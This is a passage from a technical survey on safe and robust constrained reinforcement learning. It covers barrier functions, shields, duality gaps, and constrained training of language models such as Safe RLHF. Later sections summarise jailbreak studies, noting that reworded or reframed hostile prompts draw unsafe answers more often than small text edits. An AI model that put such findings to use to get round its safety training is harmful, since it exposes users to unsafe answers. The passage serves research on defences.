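The learned margin performed best but has no formal guarantee. On a real robot dog whose position estimate drifted by up to 18% and had a further sideways error of 15 centimetres, the ordinary filter allowed collisions in three of ten trials, and the learned one allowed none. This is weak evidence on its own, since chance alone would put all three collisions in the ordinary filter's trials about one time in ten.

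### How these guarantees compare with a limit on expected cost

A barrier function enforces safety at every moment of every run, whereas a CMDP limits only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this limitation for its own guarantee. Its theorem holds "with high probability", which means that learning is likely to produce a policy whose expected cost is within the budget, not that each run is likely to stay within it.

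If only states outside the safe set have a cost, a working filter keeps the cost at zero and so satisfies any budget. But the designer must know the dynamics, the safe set and the largest possible error, none of which PPO-Lagrangian requires. The guarantee also doesn't weaken gradually. It no longer applies once the error exceeds the assumed bound, as when a perception system misses a pedestrian entirely.

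A shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for agents that cannot observe the full state. The method requires a finite set of states and a list of the possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. As the agent acts, a program tracks every state the agent might be in. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid all bad states afterwards, whichever of the tracked states is the true one.

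The probability of reaching a bad state is then zero, both during and after training. Listing transitions that never happen only makes the shield more restrictive, but omitting a possible one can invalidate the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues objected to modelling worst-case errors with fixed probabilities, but this objection doesn't apply to a shield, which uses no probabilities. If the list contains every observation an adversary could produce in each state, the guarantee also holds against that adversary.

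The delivery robot example shows how much this certainty can reduce the reward. The table gives the best reward per step under the usual limit of 0.1 on the average cost, and under a shield that rules out any fast run through a crowd.

| Readings | Limit on average cost | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 5% of crowds read as clear | 0.60 | 0 |
| Any reading may be wrong | 0.20 | 0 |

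In the second row, the designer can allow for the known error rate when the limit is on the average, but the shield cannot use that rate. The shield never lets the robot drive fast, because a reading of "clear" might come from a crowded corridor. More information would help. For example, a second sensor that never misses a crowd would let the shield rule out a crowd whenever that sensor reported a clear corridor.

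## Why duality can fail under worst cases and hidden states

A designer who finds a shield too restrictive can instead train the policy to keep its expected cost within the budget under the worst perturbation. This training usually still uses a Lagrange multiplier, so it relies on strong duality. An ordinary CMDP has a zero duality gap, but the gap can be positive when reward and cost are each evaluated under their own worst case. It can also be positive when an agent without memory cannot tell two states apart.

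### Separate worst cases for reward and cost

Most of the theory concerns changed dynamics. A robust CMDP replaces the transition probabilities $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones and poses the problem

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, P) \le d.$$

The uncertainty set might cover every level of friction a warehouse floor could have. The worst case for safety may differ from the worst case for reward, since a slippery floor may cause the most collisions and a sticky one the slowest deliveries.

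Paternain and colleagues prove that the ordinary duality gap is zero by using the facts that returns are linear in occupancy measures and that the average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. In a robust CMDP, a policy has a different occupancy measure for each $P$. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that the Lagrangian then combines a reward from one environment with a cost from another. No single reward $r - \lambda c$ in one environment gives the same total. The averaging step also fails, because the policy that reproduces the average may be different for each $P$.

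### A two-state example

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an example of such a gap in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. One can picture it as a robot that works in one place and must sometimes visit a charging station. The robot earns 1 for each step at work, where it can either stay or try to leave for the station. It earns nothing at the station and returns to work after one step. An attempt to leave fails with probability $p$, which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted number of visits must be at least 0.1. This is equivalent to a cost of 1 for each step away from the station and a budget of 1.9 for the discounted total cost, because the discount weights of all steps add up to 2.

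Let $x$ be the probability that the robot tries to leave when it is at work. For a known $p$, its returns are

$$\text{reward} = \frac{4}{2 + x(1-p)}, \qquad \text{visits} = \frac{2x(1-p)}{2 + x(1-p)}.$$

They always add up to 2, so each extra visit costs exactly 1 unit of reward and there is no gap. If $p$ is unknown, the worst case for reward is $p = 0.25$, when the robot leaves work most easily. The worst case for visits is $p = 0.75$, when it most often fails to leave. The worst-case returns are therefore

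$$\text{reward} = \frac{4}{2 + 0.75x}, \qquad \text{visits} = \frac{2x}{8 + x}.$$

The requirement of 0.1 visits needs $x = 0.421$, which gives a reward of 1.727. More generally, the best worst-case reward for a required level $v$ is

$$P(v) = \frac{3}{1+v} - 1.$$

This curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, which strong duality does not allow. The dual value lies on that line, $2 - \tfrac{27}{11}v$.

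| Required visits | Constrained value | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.857 | 1.877 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.727 | 1.755 | 0.027 |
| 0.15 | 1.609 | 1.632 | 0.023 |
| 2/9 | 1.455 | 1.455 | 0 |

The gap at 0.1 is close to the largest in this example, but it is only 1.6% of the constrained value. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, for a required level of 1. No policy can reach that level, since even a robot that always tries to leave is guaranteed only 2/9 of a visit. At that level, their formula gives a probability of 8 for leaving, which is impossible. The example still proves their point at any level strictly between 0 and 2/9.

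The averaging argument fails here because a memoryless policy cannot always match a mixture of policies. Suppose the robot decides at the start of each episode either to try to leave at every opportunity, with probability 0.45, or never to leave. Its worst-case visits are then $0.45 \times 2/9 = 0.1$, and its worst-case reward is 1.755, the dual value. In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy would match this mixture. Here, matching its visits at $p = 0.75$ requires $x = 0.421$, while matching its reward at $p = 0.25$ requires $x = 0.373$, so no single $x$ does both.

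*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) closes the gap by allowing mixtures of this kind. Ma and colleagues explain that its agent draws a deterministic policy at the start of each round. This is a solution only if the designer is willing to change the problem. The robot above never visits its charger in 55% of episodes, and an operator may prefer a policy that behaves the same way every time, even if its reward is slightly lower.

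### What the gap does to training

The optimal multiplier in the two-state example is $27/11$, or about 2.45. With this multiplier, the Lagrangian has two maximisers, never leaving and always trying to leave. The first violates the requirement, and the second earns 1.455, 16% less than the best feasible policy. In an ordinary CMDP, the best feasible policy is among the maximisers at the optimal multiplier, but here it does not maximise the Lagrangian for any multiplier.

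Small gradient steps do not help. The gradient at the correct policy, $x = 0.421$, is zero only when the multiplier is 2.48, and with that multiplier the policy is a local minimum of the Lagrangian. If the policy drifts slightly to either side, the next updates push it further away. In the earlier spring comparison for oscillating costs, this is negative friction, which makes the swings grow.

However, Ma and colleagues note that a duality gap does not rule out a primal-dual algorithm that converges to the best policy.

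### States that look alike

Corrupted observations can create a duality gap even when the dynamics are known and there is only one adversary. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B twice, with no discounting. Choosing A both times earns a reward of 1, choosing B both times earns 2, and choosing one of each earns nothing. Choosing B first has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.5.

If the agent can see its first choice, it should start with B half the time and then repeat whatever it chose. This earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ at a cost of exactly 0.5.

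Now suppose an adversary makes every state look the same, and the agent has no memory. It must choose B with the same probability $q$ both times, so its returns are

$$J_r = (1-q)^2 + 2q^2, \qquad J_c = q.$$

The best choice within the budget is $q = 0$, which earns 1. Setting $q = 0.5$ uses the whole budget but earns only 0.75, because the agent often chooses a mixed pair.

For any multiplier, the Lagrangian $J_r - \lambda(J_c - 0.5)$ is convex in $q$, so its maximum is at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$:

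$$D(\lambda) = \max\big(1 + 0.5\lambda,\ 2 - 0.5\lambda\big).$$

The minimum is 1.5, at $\lambda = 1$. The dual value is therefore the same as for an agent that sees its first choice, and the gap is 0.5.

Each attacked policy $\pi\circ\nu$ is still a policy of the original CMDP, but the agent must now choose actions the same way in states that look the same. The policies that meet this condition no longer include the average of "always A" and "always B". The agent can recover this average, and the reward of 1.5, by tossing a coin once per episode and remembering the result. The random input that Liu and colleagues add to their policies serves as such a coin, since it is drawn at the start and then held constant. If the agent instead knew which of the two steps it was on, its best reward within the budget would still be 1.

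The duality gap is large here, but a designer who kept the best feasible policy seen in training could still find the best memoryless policy, "Always A", because it maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda = 1$. However, the designer cannot tell from the multiplier that reaching the dual value of 1.5 requires randomisation or memory.

Similarly, constrained problems with several agents can have a strictly positive duality gap, as shown in earlier work cited by *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024). The A/B problem is an example if two agents make one choice each and cannot coordinate. The best reward within the budget is then 1 and the dual value is 1.5, the same values as for the single agent that knows the step number.

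*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) proves that the duality gap is zero for partially observable problems when policies may depend on the full history. Its companion, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), proves the same and applies the result to learning. Both proofs require a convex set of policies. A single agent that remembers its observations and actions can reproduce any random mixture of policies, but teammates who randomise separately may need a shared source of randomness to do so.

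Neither kind of gap appears in the delivery robot's corridor. If an adversary can make any reading wrong, the robot can guarantee a reward of at most 0.2 per step within its budget, and the dual value is also 0.2, at a multiplier of 2. The robot's actions do not affect later corridors, so its returns are linear in its action probabilities under each adversary. Both examples with a gap depend on an action that changes what happens later.

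### The epigraph form and binary search

The epigraph form avoids the multiplier. It turns the reward into a second constraint and asks whether any policy can reach a target $y$. For each policy, the larger of the two shortfalls is

$$\Delta_y(\pi) = \max\Big\{\,y - \min_{P} J_r(\pi,P),\ \ \max_{P} J_c(\pi,P) - d\,\Big\}.$$

If some policy makes $\Delta_y$ zero or less, the target is achievable within the budget. A binary search then finds the highest achievable target. For the robot with the charging station, targets of 1 and 1.5 succeed, 1.75 fails and 1.625 succeeds. Halving the range from 0 to 2 ten times locates the answer, 1.727, to within 0.002. The reformulation is exact whether or not there is a duality gap.

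Minimising $\Delta_y$ over policies is the hard part. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues do this with a policy gradient that always works on the larger shortfall. They avoid a weighted sum because the gradients of reward and cost can cancel even at a poor policy. They construct a problem with two possible environments in which a policy gradient on the Lagrangian gets stuck at a value at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ worse than the best, even at an optimal multiplier. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs of at most 1 per step, this gap is 18.6 out of a maximum total of 100.

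They also claimed a proof that their algorithm always comes close to the best policy. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is false. The faulty step allowed the minimising side of a minimax problem to average its options, which can change the result. For example, if that side must choose $y = -1$ or $y = 1$ and the other side then picks $x$ between −1 and 1 to maximise $xy$, the result is 1, but it drops to 0 if the minimising side may also choose the average, $y = 0$. The 2024 paper now carries an erratum that withdraws its main guarantee.

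The A/B problem shows how the search can fail. Suppose the search tests a target of 1 and starts from "always B". The algorithm lowers $q$ to reduce the cost until $q = 0.61$, where the reward is 0.11 too low and the cost is 0.11 too high. A small change in either direction makes one of the two worse, so the algorithm stops and rejects the target, even though "always A" earns 1 at no cost. From this starting point, the search accepts only targets up to 0.75.

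In experiments on small random problems with five constraints, averaged over ten seeds, the epigraph algorithm quickly found feasible policies with a low objective cost in all three settings. A Lagrangian algorithm failed to find a feasible policy in some of them. These results are still evidence that the epigraph algorithm can work, but a failed search no longer proves that a target is impossible.

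### Policy gradients against the worst case

A robust policy gradient finds the worst environment for the current policy and improves the policy there. As Ma and colleagues recount, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) applied this idea to constrained problems by putting worst-case values into a standard policy-gradient formula. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) objected that the worst environment changes with the policy, so the 2020 method's updates did not follow the true gradient. They corrected the gradient but kept the Lagrange multiplier and assumed strong duality.

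A gradient method may get stuck near a poor policy even when its gradient is correct. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) give an unconstrained example with three states, two actions and two possible environments. Always choosing the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always choosing the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Yet every small departure from always choosing the second action raises the worst-case cost, because any change that lowers the cost in one environment raises it in the other. A gradient method that starts at this policy with a small step size $\eta$ never moves any action probability more than $3\eta$ from its starting value.

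No other algorithm can be fast on all such problems unless P = NP. If the set $\mathcal{P}$ is an arbitrary finite list of environments, finding a policy within $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$ of the best is NP-hard. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even getting within 48 of the best, out of a possible 100, is NP-hard. For robust CMDPs, deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard even if $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. The difficulty there comes from having several costs. With one cost and a rectangular set, dynamic programming can find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which shows whether the budget can be met.

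Kitamura and colleagues also prove that gradient methods succeed if every state is a possible starting state and either of two conditions holds. The first is that each policy has a single worst set of transition probabilities. The second is that, for each policy, one of the worst environments gives the highest future cost for every state and action at once. Penalizing the adversary for departing from a nominal environment can make the worst case unique. But the first condition fails in the epigraph form of the charging example, because the best policy is at the limit for both reward and visits, and the two have different worst environments.

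### Rectified robust policy optimisation

Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, RRPO, also does without a multiplier. It keeps a record of the best reward found so far and repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case cost.
2. If the cost exceeds the budget by more than a tolerance $\delta$, change the policy to lower the cost.
3. If the cost is acceptable but the reward is more than $\delta$ below the record, change the policy to raise the reward.
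4. Otherwise, save the policy and update the record.

Like RRPO, the earlier algorithm CRPO alternates between optimizing cost and reward, but it returns a randomly chosen policy from its acceptable ones. RRPO returns the best policy it has saved, which made the final reward much less variable in the RRPO paper's tests.

The guarantee has an error that more training cannot remove. Let $c$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state probabilities of any two environments in the set, and let $\ell$ measure how strongly such differences affect the states that the agent visits. After about $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations, the worst-case reward is within

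$$\epsilon + \frac{4\ell c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the best. The tolerance $\delta$ must be larger than the same leftover term, so it limits what the theorem promises about safety too. An earlier version of the paper omitted the term, and Ma and colleagues added it after public review exposed a mistake in the proof.

The leftover can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\ell = 1$ and $c = 0.001$, it is 40, while the return can be at most 100. In the charging example, $c = 0.5$ and $\ell$ is at least 0.32, so the leftover is at least 2.6. This exceeds the largest possible return, which is 2, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the problem that motivated the algorithm.

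The experiments are more encouraging. On a small grid where the agent might slip, RRPO learned a longer, safer route, while CRPO, trained without slips, took the shortest one. On a simulated running robot, RRPO earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method while staying within an energy limit. Each result averages three runs. None of the tests measured a duality gap, so something else may explain RRPO's advantage.

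### Optimistic learning against an adversarial policy

The methods above assume that the designer can evaluate a policy's worst case. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study an agent that must learn the dynamics while an opponent interferes. Their example is a car merging into a lane where other drivers may block it or speed up. The opponent follows its own policy, $\bar\pi$. The next state depends on the current state, both sides' actions and random noise, through a function the agent does not know.

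Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, replaces the multiplier with a fixed, heavy penalty that applies only above the budget. Written with costs, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_r(\pi,\bar\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi,\bar\pi) - d\big)\Big].$$

A policy that is safe against every opponent never pays the penalty, so the opponent can only lower its reward. One opponent can therefore stand in for two. The same objective, applied to the charging example with $p$ as the opponent's choice, gives these results:

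| Method | Probability of trying to leave | Worst-case reward | Worst-case visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Lagrangian, $\lambda = 2.45$ | 0 or 1 | 2.000 or 1.455 | 0 or 0.222 |
| Penalty on violations, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.355 | 1.765 | 0.085 |
| Penalty on violations, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.414 | 1.731 | 0.098 |

The penalty gives a policy close to the correct one, which the Lagrangian does not find. At any finite $\lambda$, this policy still violates the constraint by a small amount, roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$.

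In each episode, the agent picks its policy using the most favourable dynamics that still fit the data, which encourages it to explore. The opponent uses the least favourable. The data from their encounter then improve the model. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, Ganguly and colleagues bound the regret, measured in worst-case reward, and the total violation

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t) - d\big),$$

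in which a cautious episode cannot offset a dangerous one. If the model is easy enough to learn, both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so the averages per episode go to zero.

Both bounds contain a factor $C^H$, where $C$ depends on how sharply the dynamics, the model's uncertainty and the two policies change with the state. If $C = 2$, lengthening an episode from 10 steps to 20 multiplies this factor by 1,024. The bounds show that learning eventually succeeds, but they give no useful estimate of how long it would take for a robot with long episodes.

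The violation total also counts only violations against the opponent $\bar\pi_t$ that played, which may not be the worst one for safety. In the charging example with $\lambda = 10$, the opponent does equally well by lowering the reward with $p = 0.25$ or by causing a violation with $p = 0.75$. If it chooses $p = 0.25$, the recorded violation is zero, even though the policy would violate the constraint at $p = 0.75$.

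Ganguly and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright. It stayed within the cost limit in both. They compared it only with a version that ignores the constraint, so the tests do not show an advantage over other safe methods. That version broke the limit for most of training on the cart task.

### Why the guarantees do not extend to wrong observations

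The guarantees for the epigraph form, robust policy gradients, RRPO and RHC-UCRL cover only changed dynamics. Even in the cart experiment, the opponent changes the cart's actual velocity, not the agent's reading of it.

One can try to rewrite an observation adversary as a change in dynamics. If the adversary shows $\tilde{s}$ in state $s$, the next state follows the distribution

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

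The set of distributions that the adversary can produce therefore depends on the policy. The adversary has no influence over an agent that always chooses A, but a great deal over one that reacts strongly to its readings. A robust CMDP instead fixes the set $\mathcal{P}$ in advance, and the convergence proofs rely on its being fixed.

In a small problem, a program can compute a fixed policy's worst-case reward and cost under wrong observations, and the epigraph form or RRPO could use those values. The binary search would then test the right condition, but a gradient method is not guaranteed to find a policy that satisfies it. In the A/B problem, it can miss a policy as simple as "always A", even though the adversary's rule never changes.

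## Constrained training of language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used constrained MDPs to train language models. The observation is the user's prompt $x$, the action is the model's answer $y$, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model itself. No simulator can measure how helpful or harmful an answer is, so two further neural networks, trained on human judgements, estimate the reward $r(x,y)$ and the cost $c(x,y)$. The usual problem is

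$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d,$$

where the averages run over a collection of prompts and the model's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training, and the divergence term keeps the trained model close to it. If each conversation is one question and one answer, the answer has no effect on the next prompt, just as the delivery robot's speed has no effect on the next corridor.

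### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train an assistant on people's preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a safety constraint to RLHF and solved the resulting problem with PPO-Lagrangian. *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplied the data-labelling scheme, had already reported a smaller experiment of the same kind.

In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two answers is better overall. Dai and colleagues asked 70 crowdworkers to label each answer as harmful or harmless across 14 categories, then rank pairs separately for helpfulness and harm. They agreed with each other more often on the separate rankings (69% and 67%) than on a single overall preference (62%).

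For a pair in which answer $w$ is more harmful than answer $l$, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma(c_w - c_l) - \log\sigma(s_w c_w) - \log\sigma(s_l c_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term teaches the model the ranking. The other two fix the zero point, so that harmful answers get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

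Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two. Their multiplier changes on a logarithmic scale,

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda\,(J_c - d),$$

which keeps it positive. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, it rises by 8%.

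Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model, added the prompts that had produced harmful answers, and collected new human judgements. Crowdworkers judged that the starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds the figure was 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and found that they all balanced helpfulness and harm less well than the learned multiplier. This is surprising in theory, because the divergence term gives each value of $\lambda$ a single best policy, as the bonus for randomness did for the delivery robot, so training with a fixed weight of $\lambda^*$ should lead to the same model. Their grid of weights may have been too coarse.

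### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed how to find $\lambda^*$ without training anything. For a given multiplier, the best policy reweights the reference model's answers,

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta},$$

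and substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the dual function in closed form:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda (c(x,y) - d))/\beta}\Big].$$

The right side involves only answers from the reference model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and minimised $D$. They then trained the model once, with the fixed reward $r - \lambda^* c$.

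Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request half the time and refuses the other half. Complying has a reward of 1 and a cost of 4, refusing has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4, $\beta$ is 1, and the limit on the average cost is −3. The average cost equals the limit when the model complies one time in eight, which is odds of 1/7. The trained model's odds of complying are $e^{1-8\lambda}$, and setting these equal to 1/7 gives $\lambda^* \approx 0.37$.

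In the experiments, the predicted gains in safety were close to those measured in the trained models. These models also did better than the first-round Safe RLHF model in comparisons judged by GPT-4, so adjusting the multiplier during training does not seem essential. The estimated multiplier was stable with about 600 prompts but tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict limits. This may be because samples can miss rare safe answers. If the reference model refuses a request 1% of the time, a sample of 128 answers has a 28% chance of containing no refusals.

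### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

The model in the example meets its limit of −3 and still complies with a dangerous request one time in eight. The robots' costs were never negative, but here a very safe answer has a negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful answer in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If two answers have costs of −10 and 5, their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero although the second answer is harmful. In one of the paper's experiments, the initial model's average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its answers were harmful, and training with the ordinary constraint made it no safer.

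Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation, charges only for positive costs:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max(0,\ c(x,y))\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The costs of −10 and 5 now count as 0 and 5. In each batch, the language model is trained for helpfulness alone on answers that the cost model scores as safe, and for a weighted combination of helpfulness and lower cost on the others. The penalty $\lambda$ grows with the average of $\max(0, c)$ and never falls. It needs an upper limit because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so this average never reaches zero. No policy is strictly feasible for such a constraint, so the usual guarantee of strong duality no longer applies.

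The table gives Peng and colleagues' results for two small models. The "Stepwise" method, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), trains for one of the two goals and then the other.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
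| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise | −8.3 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Stepwise | 4.1 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca has an average cost far below any limit Dai and colleagues set, yet 9% of its answers count as harmful. The last two columns are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts.

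Rectified training produced the largest share of safe answers in every comparison. Peng and colleagues trained all the Llama models themselves but used released versions of the two rival Alpaca models, so the Llama comparison is fairer. But there, rectified training also lowered the average cost much more than Safe RLHF did, so a stricter limit might have given Safe RLHF part of the same benefit.

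### Guarantees and methods from 2025 and 2026

Safe RLHF was introduced without a proof that the trained model would meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead requires the trained model to satisfy the limit with high probability. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation, but leaves open the case of policies represented by a neural network, where the problem may not be convex. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats Safe RLHF and one-shot dualisation as special cases of one algorithm, and proposes a version whose final policy converges, not just the average over training.

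*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the multiplier while the model generates its answer. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which is directly relevant to safety compensation. The original method remains in use. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on the Safe RLHF problem with the published reward and cost models.

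*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty on violations, $\lambda\max(0,\ J_c - d)$, which RHC-UCRL also uses. It proves that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof requires the expected reward to be non-negative; otherwise $\lambda$ must be twice as large. Rectified policy optimisation uses a similar formula, but here the maximum applies to the average cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

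None of these guarantees covers each individual answer of a trained neural network. Pandit and colleagues come closest by checking answers when the model is used. The model generates ten answers, and a program picks the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda\max(0,\ c - d)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, $c$ is its cost and $d$ is the limit on cost. If at least one answer is safe and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen answer's cost is at most slightly over the limit. In a test with 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of their model's chosen answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

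### Hostile and reworded prompts

The budget limits average harm over the training prompts. It does not limit harm on prompts from a different distribution, such as those a user words to get around the model's training. Dai and colleagues found prompts that drew harmful answers from the models they had just trained. Their final figure of 2.45% covers some hostile prompts, because they put a tenth of those from each round of attacks into the evaluation set, but the model had trained on others from the same rounds.

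There is otherwise very little direct evidence on Lagrangian-trained models. Pandit and colleagues gave Safe RLHF 120 hostile prompts it had not seen before, and it answered 98 of them unsafely. On a separate set of 200 openly harmful requests, human judges found that it correctly refused 179. Because the requests were different, and Pandit and colleagues used their own cost model to judge the 120 answers, the contrast only suggests that hostile wording matters a great deal. No study appears to have tested a Lagrangian-trained model on the same requests before and after rewording, which would be needed to test the constraint under changed prompts.

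Pandit and colleagues' own model gave unsafe answers to 14 of the 120 prompts, even though the cost model used to score it had also been used to train it. When they raised the fixed penalty to 30, all its answers to ordinary and hostile prompts were safe according to the cost model, but many became unhelpful. The robots trained under attack similarly gave up reward for a safety margin.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested language models with and without attacks, and found that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 21 points for three systems in its "accessible" group, while three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The benchmark does not single out systems trained with a Lagrange multiplier, so it cannot show whether such training makes a model more or less robust.

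### Why text has no perturbation radius

The state-adversarial model can represent hostile wording by separating the request $z$ from its wording $x$. The harm depends on the request and the answer, but the language model receives only the wording. The adversary chooses $x$ from all wordings of the same request.

Subtraction is enough to check whether a robot's reading is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, but text has no comparable test. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning, while a translation changes almost every character and preserves it. A radius that counted changed characters would therefore include requests with different meanings and exclude most rewordings of the same request. The MLCommons results are consistent with this. Small changes to the text were among the least effective attacks, producing unsafe answers 12% to 15% of the time, compared with about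 a third for changes to the framing of the request.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and one could define a radius around that list. But most points within the radius would not correspond to any text, just as an altered list of 128 camera numbers may not correspond to any image. Pandit and colleagues make a related point about SmoothLLM, a defence whose guarantee covers limited changes to the prompt but not changes that disguise its intent.

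Proofs based on a policy's smoothness can't be applied without a suitable radius. Someone also has to decide which wordings count as the same request. Extra context can disguise a harmful purpose, but it can also make an answer appropriate, as when a nurse asks about a dangerous dose.

### Errors in the harm score

In the robot experiments, the cost was computed from the true state, so it could still measure the harm during training under attack, even when the observations were wrong. A language model's cost comes from another neural network, and if that network is wrong, the Lagrange multiplier is updated using an incorrect cost.

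A uniform error in the cost model's scores only shifts the budget. If every score is 1 too low, a limit of −3 acts as a limit of −2. Uneven errors do more damage, even without an attacker or a misleading prompt, because training favours helpful answers that the cost model scores too low. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the cost model scores both complying and refusing at −4. The cost then cancels out of the comparison, and the language model complies 73% of the time instead of 12.5%, whatever the multiplier.

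Huang and colleagues prove that, if the true optimum is also feasible under the learned models, the true constraint violation grows at most in proportion to the cost model's typical error. But they measure that error on the reference model's answers, and the trained model may give answers that the reference model rarely gave.

Pandit and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the cost model and the training objective. They had human judges assess the answers to prompts from their own test set.

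| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

With the learned multiplier, replacing the cost model raised the safe share by 11 points, compared with 6 points from changing only the objective. The new cost model was trained on data that the same team collected and labelled, so the test may favour it.

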